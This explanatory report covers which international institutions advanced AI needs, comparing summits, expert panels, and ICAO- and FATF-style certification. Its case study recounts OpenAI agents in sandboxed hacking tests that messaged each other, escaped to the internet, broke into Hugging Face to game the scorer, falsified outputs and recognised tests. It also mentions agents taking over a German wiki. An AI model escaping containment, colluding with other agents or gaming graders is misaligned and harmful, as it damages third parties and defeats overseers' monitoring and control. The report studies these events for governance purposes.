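# Which institutions advanced AI needs, and how international summits and expert panels try to identify them

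## Advanced AI and the kinds of institution proposed for it

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work states do together, through meetings, agreements and shared organisations, to manage a technology that a few companies build and most of the world uses. For years it consisted mainly of ethics codes and statements of principle. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, describe a move from principles to institutions: standing bodies, treaties, series of summits and expert panels. Governments now disagree about which of these the most advanced systems need, and whether those systems need anything new.

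A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks.

The word "superintelligence" now causes some confusion. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning that AI has in US law. An American official who speaks of superintelligence may therefore mean any AI system. Campaigners use the word much more narrowly. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, uses it for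 swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control.

By late 2026, frontier models write most of the code at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and have solved famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. Four years earlier they could barely write a line of code, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council in September, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. Agents now do much of the work. These are models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and developers cannot always contain them. In spring 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, escaped the environment meant to hold them and then, with no human prompting, broke into Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models, as the Oxford researcher Trager (2026) recounts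 in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an article for Foreign Affairs.

### Why national rules may fall short, and why they may not

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, who included academics and staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an early and much-used case for international action. They argued that people can use an AI product from across a border and that damage from misuse or accidents also crosses borders, so a state's own rules may fail to protect even its own population. A later example comes from Australia, whose prime minister said in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and opened non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The Hugging Face breach is weaker evidence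 on this point, because both companies have their headquarters in the United States and one national law could have covered them.

Competition adds to the problem, because governments fear that strict regulation would hand the lead to a rival, and companies fear the same about slowing down. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. Three years later, Trager believes that the United States and China are each convinced they must outdo the other, and has little hope that they will soon agree on a binding treaty about the pace of development.

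Most governments also lack the means to check a frontier model for themselves. The United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Capacity is only a rough guide to who can test, because testers also need skilled staff and, above all, access to the model, which another government can take away. In 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos model and its scaled-back version, Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Testers also lack a common standard. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, but that they share no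 benchmark.

The US government rejects the idea that advanced AI needs a global authority. Its science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted states to build expertise at home and share good practice. He added that each country's representatives should make the rules for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Seven months earlier, at a summit in New Delhi, he had argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Totally Rejects Global AI Governance* reports.

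Legal scholars have a more detailed version of the view that new bodies are unnecessary. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) describe several ways to govern AI without them. A state with a large market can regulate at home and expect the effects to spread abroad. A state that controls a chokepoint in the supply of AI chips can use export controls. Many international lawyers hold that human rights law, the law of armed conflict and the rules on state responsibility already apply to AI. Existing agencies for shipping, aviation and telecommunications can extend their work to it. Maas and Villalobos study proposals for new institutions, but they warn that proponents often underestimate how far states have turned away from creating them.

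These routes suit states that have the market, the chips or the laboratories, but offer much less to others. South Africa had no provision on general-purpose AI that met the test in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), and its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026. Relying on existing agencies also leaves no one accountable, because each has only a share of the problem. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former chief of staff at the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy democracies, complains that many Security Council members used the September meeting to say that the Council should not intrude on other UN agencies.

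### Texts that states agree on, and bodies that look after them

Proposals for AI institutions tend to run together the kind of text that states adopt and the kind of body that carries it out.

A declaration is a political text that countries endorse without becoming legally bound by it. A standard specifies how to do something, such as test a model, and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A national law binds people and companies under one country's jurisdiction. A treaty binds the countries that ratify it.

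The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only binding agreement among the main international instruments on AI, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force. The convention commits states to human-rights principles for AI systems in general but contains no duty aimed at general-purpose models. The eight jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that negotiated or signed it therefore took on no such duty. Non-binding texts can also become part of binding law over time. The European Union's AI Act, for example, takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's non-binding principles.

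A summit is a meeting of leaders or ministers that usually ends in a declaration and leaves no permanent staff behind. A scientific panel brings experts together to assess the evidence and usually leaves policy to governments. A standing organisation has members, staff and money between meetings. Guey and colleagues score arrangements out of five for how much of this structure they have, with one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, a budget of their own, voting rules and a clear list of members. The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, gets two points and the EU's AI Act gets five. The OECD's principles and the Council of Europe's treaty both get four, although only the treaty is legally binding. A proposal for a new institution therefore has to specify its legal force as well as its structure.

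### Two catalogues from 2023

Serious debate about designs began in 2023, with two reviews that later authors still use. In one, Ho and colleagues first listed eight tasks that an international effort might take on. Four concern the technology: supporting safety research, building expert agreement on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. They then grouped the eight tasks into four imagined organisations.

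- **Commission on Frontier AI.** Experts would assess what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries. The difficulty is thin evidence. For a recent climate assessment, 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers, and research on advanced AI had nothing comparable.
- **Advanced AI Governance Organization.** It would set safety standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance, by anything from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres. Standards usually take a long time to negotiate, and models change quickly.
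- **Frontier AI Collaborative.** States and companies would jointly buy or build advanced systems for societies that the market serves badly. They might spread dangerous capabilities along with the useful ones.
- **AI Safety Project.** Leading researchers would get the computing power and the access to models that technical safety work requires. The project might pull them away from the companies that most need them.

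The paper was lukewarm about all four. It described the Commission's aim as worthwhile in most circumstances, but doubted that the Commission could produce agreement. It suggested that less formal panels might keep up better with the technology.

Maas and Villalobos worked from the literature instead and sorted forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. Each has precedents outside AI.

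| Model | Task | An existing body of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Give states a shared account of the facts | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments without prescribing policy |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Bring states closer on how to respond | The conferences of the parties to the UN climate convention, where member states negotiate |
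| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules and help states apply them | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets aviation standards and checks whether states regulate accordingly |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevent dangerous production, spread or use | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to verify that states keep their commitments |
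| Stabilisation and emergency response | Spot weaknesses, warn of emergencies, coordinate the response | The Financial Stability Board brings together central banks, finance ministries and supervisors |
| International joint research | Pool money and talent on a common problem | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which its member states run together |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Bring a technology to those who lack it | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, funds vaccination in low-income countries |

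Several other institutions often appear in these proposals. The International Maritime Organization does for shipping roughly what ICAO does for aviation. The G7 group of large economies founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF puts states with weak controls on grey and black lists, and banks then stop doing business there. About 200 jurisdictions apply its standards, according to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of Trager's article. The World Trade Organization administers trade rules and settles disputes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, promote disarmament and ease the peaceful use of nuclear energy, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

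*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) observes that proposals for monitoring and verification draw mainly on nuclear precedents. Critics doubt how far the comparison holds. One popular precedent, the Atomic Development Authority, was proposed in the 1946 Baruch Plan but never created. It would have held an international monopoly over nuclear activities.

Ho and colleagues' four organisations all fit in the table. The Governance Organization spans coordination and enforcement, and the other three match the models for science, joint research and access. None is devoted to political consensus-building or to emergencies. Neither review tried to establish which model works. Ho and colleagues did not claim that their grouping was the best, and Maas and Villalobos left effectiveness to later research.

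### What states have tried since

States have tried political consensus-building most often. New Delhi hosted the fourth annual AI summit in February 2026, and the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The same resolution also put the scientific model into practice by setting up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members are supposed to do for AI what the IPCC does for climate, as Deccan Chronicle reported. An objection that Maas and Villalobos recorded in 2023 applies to the panel: almost two decades of multilateral assessments came before the IPCC, and AI has had no such preparation.

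The access model has a partial counterpart in Shanghai. On July 16, 2026, twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Before the signing, Guey and colleagues found that WAICO's proposed design put development and the gap between rich and poor countries first, and gave it one point out of five for institutional machinery. The signed agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation with a headquarters. It is not yet clear whether it will distribute anything.

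Coordination has gone less far. The G7 published a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, and since February 2025 companies have been able to report through the OECD on how they follow it. This self-reporting falls far short of ICAO's checks on states. For joint research, the closest equivalent is an international network of safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes cooperate, but they remain national bodies and are far from being a joint laboratory like CERN.

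In 2023, Maas and Villalobos found so few proposals for an emergency response institution that the model had hardly any critics. The idea has since drawn more attention. At the Security Council in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked for rapid reporting systems, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports a similar request from Amodei. States had not yet built what the three were asking for.

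No international body yet enforces limits on advanced AI, though there are detailed proposals for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would create an Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, and a technical body to maintain limits on AI research, development and deployment. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals to control computing power were still concepts or in early negotiation as of April 2026. These proposals also depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how much computing went into training a model.

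## From technical safety requirements to institutional tasks

Judging proposals like these is easier if we start with what keeps an AI system safe in practice and then ask who could do that work. The six requirements that matter most here are measuring dangerous capabilities, giving outsiders access to models, setting capability thresholds, reporting incidents, protecting models from theft, and being able to stop a system. The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to all six.

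### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, using a set of 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass. A research model that OpenAI kept for internal use did most of this.

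According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the break-in came in July, though Trager places the escape in the spring. It consisted of about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Agents had begun leaving each other messages in May, during training, and one OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access late that month. The people who handled an outage in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to erase the agents' message board, but testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had built another.

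Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had contacted law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on July 19. OpenAI linked it to the intrusion the next day and announced the link on July 21.

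OpenAI then gave access to three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) finds that 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. Judging by their written reasoning, they most often joined to find out how ExploitGym scored answers so that they could trick the scorer.

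### Six requirements and who can meet them

Measuring dangerous capabilities is the easiest requirement for companies to meet. They have the model, the computing power and the engineers, and they can give the model hundreds of tasks and score its answers automatically. But they also have a commercial interest in getting reassuring results. A government that wants its own measurements needs skilled testers and secure computers more than new laws. An international body could align testing methods, as several governments already try to do through joint tests, but it would struggle to keep its own testing laboratory up to date.

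Independent evaluation means testing by people who do not work for the developer and who have enough access to judge a model's risks. Evaluators can do much of this when companies agree. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about their use. The Decoder explains that a thorough inquiry into a serious incident would need more, because investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Some questions might require retraining a model without part of its data.

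Companies may refuse access to their models, so a state needs a legal right to it. The European Commission gained powers to request information, access models and recall them on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Before then, it had to ask companies for access. OpenAI granted access to a new model in the spring, but a Commission spokesperson could only promise that the EU would get access to Anthropic's Mythos, if needed, once the powers took effect, as the privacy association IAPP reported. An international body would have only the access that the companies' home governments allowed.

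A capability threshold is a measured level of ability, set in advance, that triggers a rule or a meeting of states. In August 2026, OpenAI acted on one of its own thresholds. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that the company could no longer rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its framework. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, Fortune (2026) reported. But OpenAI had written the threshold, judged the model and chosen the response. Bilge also cites a Financial Times report that the company then dismantled the team responsible for such judgments.

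Outsiders find it hard to hold a company to a rule it wrote itself. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). To make a threshold binding, a state has to set the level and the consequence in law and employ people who can interpret the test results. An international body could agree on a common level without a laboratory, and this would fill a gap, since the companies share no benchmark.

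Incident reporting is the duty or practice of telling an authority or other states about serious AI failures and attacks, which someone first has to notice. OpenAI calculates that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but they were not running on these tests. In a separate case, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts in two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

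The reporting laws also have large gaps. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth applies only if a model uses deception to escape its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that the Hugging Face breach met all these conditions. A California emergency official later told a hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

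European law is stricter but may not have covered the breach either. Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. Those that signed the EU's code of practice, as OpenAI did, have five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these duties begin when a company places a model on the market, as The Next Web points out, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible.

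Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report surprising or dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt, including in unreleased models. The agency receiving the reports would need the power to investigate and adjust the rules, expert staff and strict confidentiality. It would also need permission to pass reports on, which some state laws restrict. The EU's AI Act already allows confidential exchange with other countries under an agreement, so sharing across borders could begin without a new organisation.

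Protecting a model from theft means protecting its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. The company is mainly responsible for guarding them. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and tightened access to others. A state can add security standards and counter-intelligence. An international body can add little, and could do harm if it kept copies of the weights. Outside testing also carries some risk. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

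The last requirement is the ability to stop a system. A developer can do this while the model runs on its own machines, provided that somebody with the authority is available. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It wants to make shutdown automatic in severe cases. Once outsiders have a model's weights, an order to stop will not reach every copy. States can make a company withdraw a model. The EU has the power to order a recall, and the United States used export controls to force a withdrawal in the Mythos case. An international order to stop would also need verification that the computing had stopped.

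| Requirement | What is possible in 2026 | Power and staff needed | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | Tests reveal many abilities but cannot rule out others | Skilled testers and secure machines; little new law | Companies and states; an international body can align methods |
| Independent access | Outsiders can study internal models and records | A right to demand access; trained investigators | Companies by consent, states by law; an international body only through states |
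| Capability thresholds | A company can pause work when it cannot rule out a danger | A level and a consequence fixed in law; experts to apply them | Companies for themselves, states for companies; an international body can broker a common level |
| Incident reporting | Monitors catch much misbehaviour where companies run them | A duty that covers unreleased models; power to investigate and share | Companies notice, states collect and investigate, an international body can pass on warnings |
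| Protection of weights | Companies can isolate their copies; published weights are beyond protection | Security standards; counter-intelligence | Mainly companies, with help from states |
| Ability to stop | A developer can halt its own runs; nobody can recall every copied model | Authority to order a halt; staff on call | Companies at once, states by order; an international body only with verification |

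### What each institution could have done in July 2026

OpenAI had by far the best chance to prevent the break-in. It had a warning in late May, working monitors that it had not switched on for these tests, and safeguards that it used for customers but not internally. METR had also raised the general danger in an assessment published in May, which concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without people's knowledge. METR had no power to act on that finding.

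In principle, a regulator could have acted. California already requires large developers to send its emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An agency with expert staff might have read such a summary and asked which internal tests ran without monitoring. An international body could have made such monitoring a common standard beforehand, but it would probably not have known about these particular tests.

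During the attack, only Hugging Face's defenders made much difference. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) explains that they analysed the intrusion with an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI because leading US models could not tell a defender from an attacker and refused to process the data. In the same article, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that companies and government testers need ways to contain such escapes and warn those affected, and that "none exist today". A warning centre would have helped only modestly in this case. If a government office had asked every large developer on July 16 whether it was running such agents, OpenAI might have found the cause perhaps three days sooner, but Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion by then.

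A public authority could have added most in the investigation afterwards. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw reasoning. Greenblatt praises this as an excellent precedent and notes that the investigators took no payment. But the agreement covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went and whether the planned remedies would suffice. Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13, although agents misused OpenAI's systems from May until July 19. An authority with investigative powers could have chosen its own questions and dates.

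Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Other governments therefore had reason to want the details, which an international body could have circulated. Instead, lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois asked the companies themselves in September to set up an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

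### Where the mapping is weak

All of this assumes that the measurements are meaningful. Testing finds failures, but it "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent", according to RESI, a nonprofit that works on AI systems with provable safety properties. In ExploitGym, for example, the score recorded whether an agent had submitted the right answer. Most of the agents had obtained that answer days earlier by cheating, and breaking into a real company did not improve their results. The scores alone therefore did not reveal the agents' ability to carry out that break-in, which was the most important ability they displayed.

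Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI's agents reasoned at length about how the scorer worked, got it wrong, and kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version did not contain. Agents deliberately falsified outputs in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, though the falsifications that the investigators saw were easy to spot. A regulator that relies on such records has to know that they are genuine.

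Results also depend on the set-up. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. Tests without these protections show what a model might do in the wrong hands or in a careless laboratory, while tests with them are closer to what customers use. A legal threshold would have to specify which set-up counts.

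There is no agreed measure of when a system is safe enough. OpenAI has put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until it has "more evidence of alignment", but has not published how much evidence would be enough. A state regulator with full access would also lack such a measure, and would have to choose between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until harm makes the evidence firm. The UN's scientific panel calls this an "evidence dilemma".

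### One body or several

The main argument for keeping the six tasks together is that they depend on one another. A threshold is useless without measurements, testers learn from incident reports what their tests missed, and an order to stop requires both measurements and incident reports. Arnold and Llerena worry that if a state agency keeps reports to itself, the people who can act on them won't see them.

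But the tasks call for different degrees of secrecy and different members. Investigators handle material that would help a thief, whereas a warning about a software flaw has to reach possible victims quickly. Many governments might join an exchange of warnings but refuse to join a body that could halt their companies' work. A single organisation would also have to investigate failures of thresholds it had set. Duplication seems to have some value too, since neither OpenAI nor the EU's AI Office found the agents on the German wiki.

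Trager proposes that one international body write safety standards and certify the states that meet them, while national regulators deal with the companies, as they do in aviation and shipping. Trager believes ministers could found such a body by declaration within months. The body could check, for instance, whether the United States requires incident reports just by reading American laws and executive orders.

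That example shows how much the plan would depend on the details of its standards. California had a reporting law in July 2026, but it did not cover the Hugging Face incident. Trager would presumably answer that standards can change fast, as they did when the Financial Action Task Force adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of September 11, 2001. The incident suggests that dividing tasks between levels would be more workable than giving them all to one body, but only if national regulators have powers that most of them still lack.

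### Whether resilience matters more than new bodies

Some researchers think the discussion puts too much weight on controlling models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They therefore argue that defences should go well beyond aligning models and limiting their spread, and that resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, should become central. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and also wants it to be the main goal of AI policy. Power grids and other critical infrastructure are an obvious place to start. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they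 can guard against the risks.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues at more length against strong controls. Nuclear non-proliferation required the IAEA, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. The essay argues that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that determined rivals can match the best models within months. If controls delay them by only a few months, defenders still need to prepare. Controls meant to achieve a longer delay would have to cover openly published models and perhaps research itself, and governments would face the same demand for controls with each new technology. According to the essay, testing before release has some use because it can give defenders time.

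Its target is the journalist Derek Thompson, who replies in effect that AI really is different because its abilities emerge unpredictably, even for its developers, and that this can justify government action to keep a product off the market. Miotti, writing in Persuasion, disputes the claim about bottlenecks. He notes that one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines that produce them, and the data centres are large enough to track from space. He concedes that better algorithms and hardware could end this opportunity within a few years.

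Both sides may be right about the bottleneck, because scarce chips limit who can reach the frontier first but do much less to stop others from catching up some months later. The underlying disagreement is about which danger is worse. If it is misuse by many people with widely available models, those who catch up matter too, and resilience is the better investment. If it is one system that nobody can control, as Miotti fears, the first builder matters most, and stronger hospitals and power grids would come too late.

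The Hugging Face incident gives the resilience camp some good evidence. Hugging Face was well prepared and stopped the attack with its own AI, but it needed an open model to do so. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Yet the agents had already taken data and credentials before they were stopped, and Hugging Face could not tell where the agents came from. Limits on releasing models would not have helped either, because the attack came from a model still internal to OpenAI. Somebody would have needed to see OpenAI's internal work, which preparedness elsewhere in society does not make possible.

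Kapoor and colleagues want a role for both new and existing institutions, with serious reform of the existing ones. But resilience depends on competent everyday policymaking, and the newsletter's own essay describes the US federal government as sclerotic. An international body would have the same problem, since it would rely on that government for access to the models, incident reports and any order to stop.

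## A standards body enforced through market access

An international body could influence AI companies indirectly, by assessing the governments that regulate them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls this jurisdictional certification. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would write minimum safety standards and certify the states whose laws and regulators meet them. Certified states would then restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones. The plan excludes systems that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

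Trager returned to the plan in Foreign Affairs on December 3, 2026, proposing a quicker way to found the body and more specific content for its standards.

### From a standard to a closed market

The process starts with a standard for governments, which in the 2023 version might require each state to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and large data centres. The paper's example thresholds were 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of computing work) for a model and 1,000 high-grade chips for a data centre. Before training, a developer would tell its regulator what data and hardware it planned to use, and the regulator would be able to check that the run took place on that hardware. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed customers.

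Each state writes these duties into its own law, and the IAIO then audits both the statutes and the regulator's ability to enforce them. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, while keeping the power to punish them. States with leading laboratories would do their own monitoring, which would give foreign inspectors less chance to learn trade secrets.

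A state that passes gets a certificate. Certified states stop importing products with uncertified AI in their supply chain, and they can also stop exporting chips and other inputs to states that fail. Trager and colleagues add an optional clause under which a state keeps its certificate only if its own law contains these trade bans. Normally, punishing a rule-breaker takes political will, and every state would rather leave it to others. The clause makes punishment the default, so a state has to make an effort to avoid imposing it. But it also makes the scheme brittle, because the departure of one large market could set off others.

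The standards in Trager's 2026 version could forbid models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and could require third-party safety evaluations. They could also allow AI to develop the next generation of AI only under strict supervision, and only where people can stop the process. Trager is also more specific about exports. The Netherlands could withhold its chip-making machines, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan the materials for making chips.

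States that comply would also be rewarded with access to advanced models, computing power and trade agreements, according to the Bulgarian summary of the article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*. Companies that rent out computing power would look for violations on their machines and report them, much as banks report suspicious payments. Since every member state would impose the same duty, providers would not need to fear losing customers to a laxer country.

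Trager wants to found the body by a declaration of leaders or ministers. A short paragraph in a G7 text was enough to create the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The legal scholar Jianyun Huang, however, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that only a treaty can give an AI organisation credible enforcement powers. Huang would start with a framework convention and add stricter protocols as states come to agree. Huang acknowledges that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) statute took many years to conclude, the kind of delay Trager hopes to avoid.

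### What the method has achieved in aviation and banking

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes the results of its audits of states, but it has no power to ground an aircraft. A state that departs from an ICAO standard only has to disclose it. Völkerrechtsblog credits this duty with creating a culture of compliance, because other states can see which ones fall short. National regulators apply stronger pressure. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related rules. ICAO also helps states fix shortcomings. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

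FATF has 40 recommendations against money laundering and related crimes, and members assess one another's compliance. RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026) explains that being on FATF's grey list can deter investment in a country and make banking with other economies more expensive. In June 2026 FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to that list, removed Namibia and Algeria, and kept Iran on its black list, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Banks have strong reasons to leave listed countries because, as Trager points out, a bank that mishandles a risky client can be fined billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollars.

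Trager and colleagues count 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. ICAO deserves only part of the credit, because aircraft and navigation also improved enormously and ICAO began its universal audits of states only in 1999.

The share of countries that complied with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. This is good evidence that FATF's lists change national laws, but much weaker evidence that they reduce money laundering. FATF grades effectiveness separately, on eleven outcomes. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) notes that countries apply the standards with varying success, which lets criminals seek out the weakest jurisdiction. Shlomit Wagman, who helped to design and evaluate the standards, seems right to say in Fortune (2026) that the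 system is "far from perfect" but did change behaviour at scale. Hoffman and colleagues' 2022 study of international treaties, which Trager and colleagues cite, gives the method some broader support. It found that treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

But the comparison with AI has a serious weakness. In aviation and banking, countries with the largest markets mostly put pressure on states that need access to them. An airline from a small country may badly need to land in New York, but American AI developers already have access to the American market. The great powers also want much the same things from aviation safety, while Trager and colleagues accept that these powers have diverging interests in AI regulation.

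### How large the group has to be

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer sells $100 billion of AI services a year: $50 billion in the United States, where it is based, $20 billion in Europe, $20 billion in Japan, India, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf states, and $10 billion everywhere else. Meeting the standard would cost it $12 billion a year, including tests, audits, security and the sales it loses by releasing models later. The developer complies if it would lose more than $12 billion a year by being shut out of the markets that require the standard.

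If the ban stops all sales, Europe alone is a large enough group, because $20 billion is more than $12 billion. But software bans are hard to enforce. Customers can reach a model through a reseller in another country, and nobody can stop published weights at a border. The rule on supply chains is even harder to apply, because AI now writes so much code that customs officers would have to block a huge amount of ordinary software or let most of it through. If half the sales continue despite the ban, it costs the developer only $10 billion, and the developer can afford to refuse.

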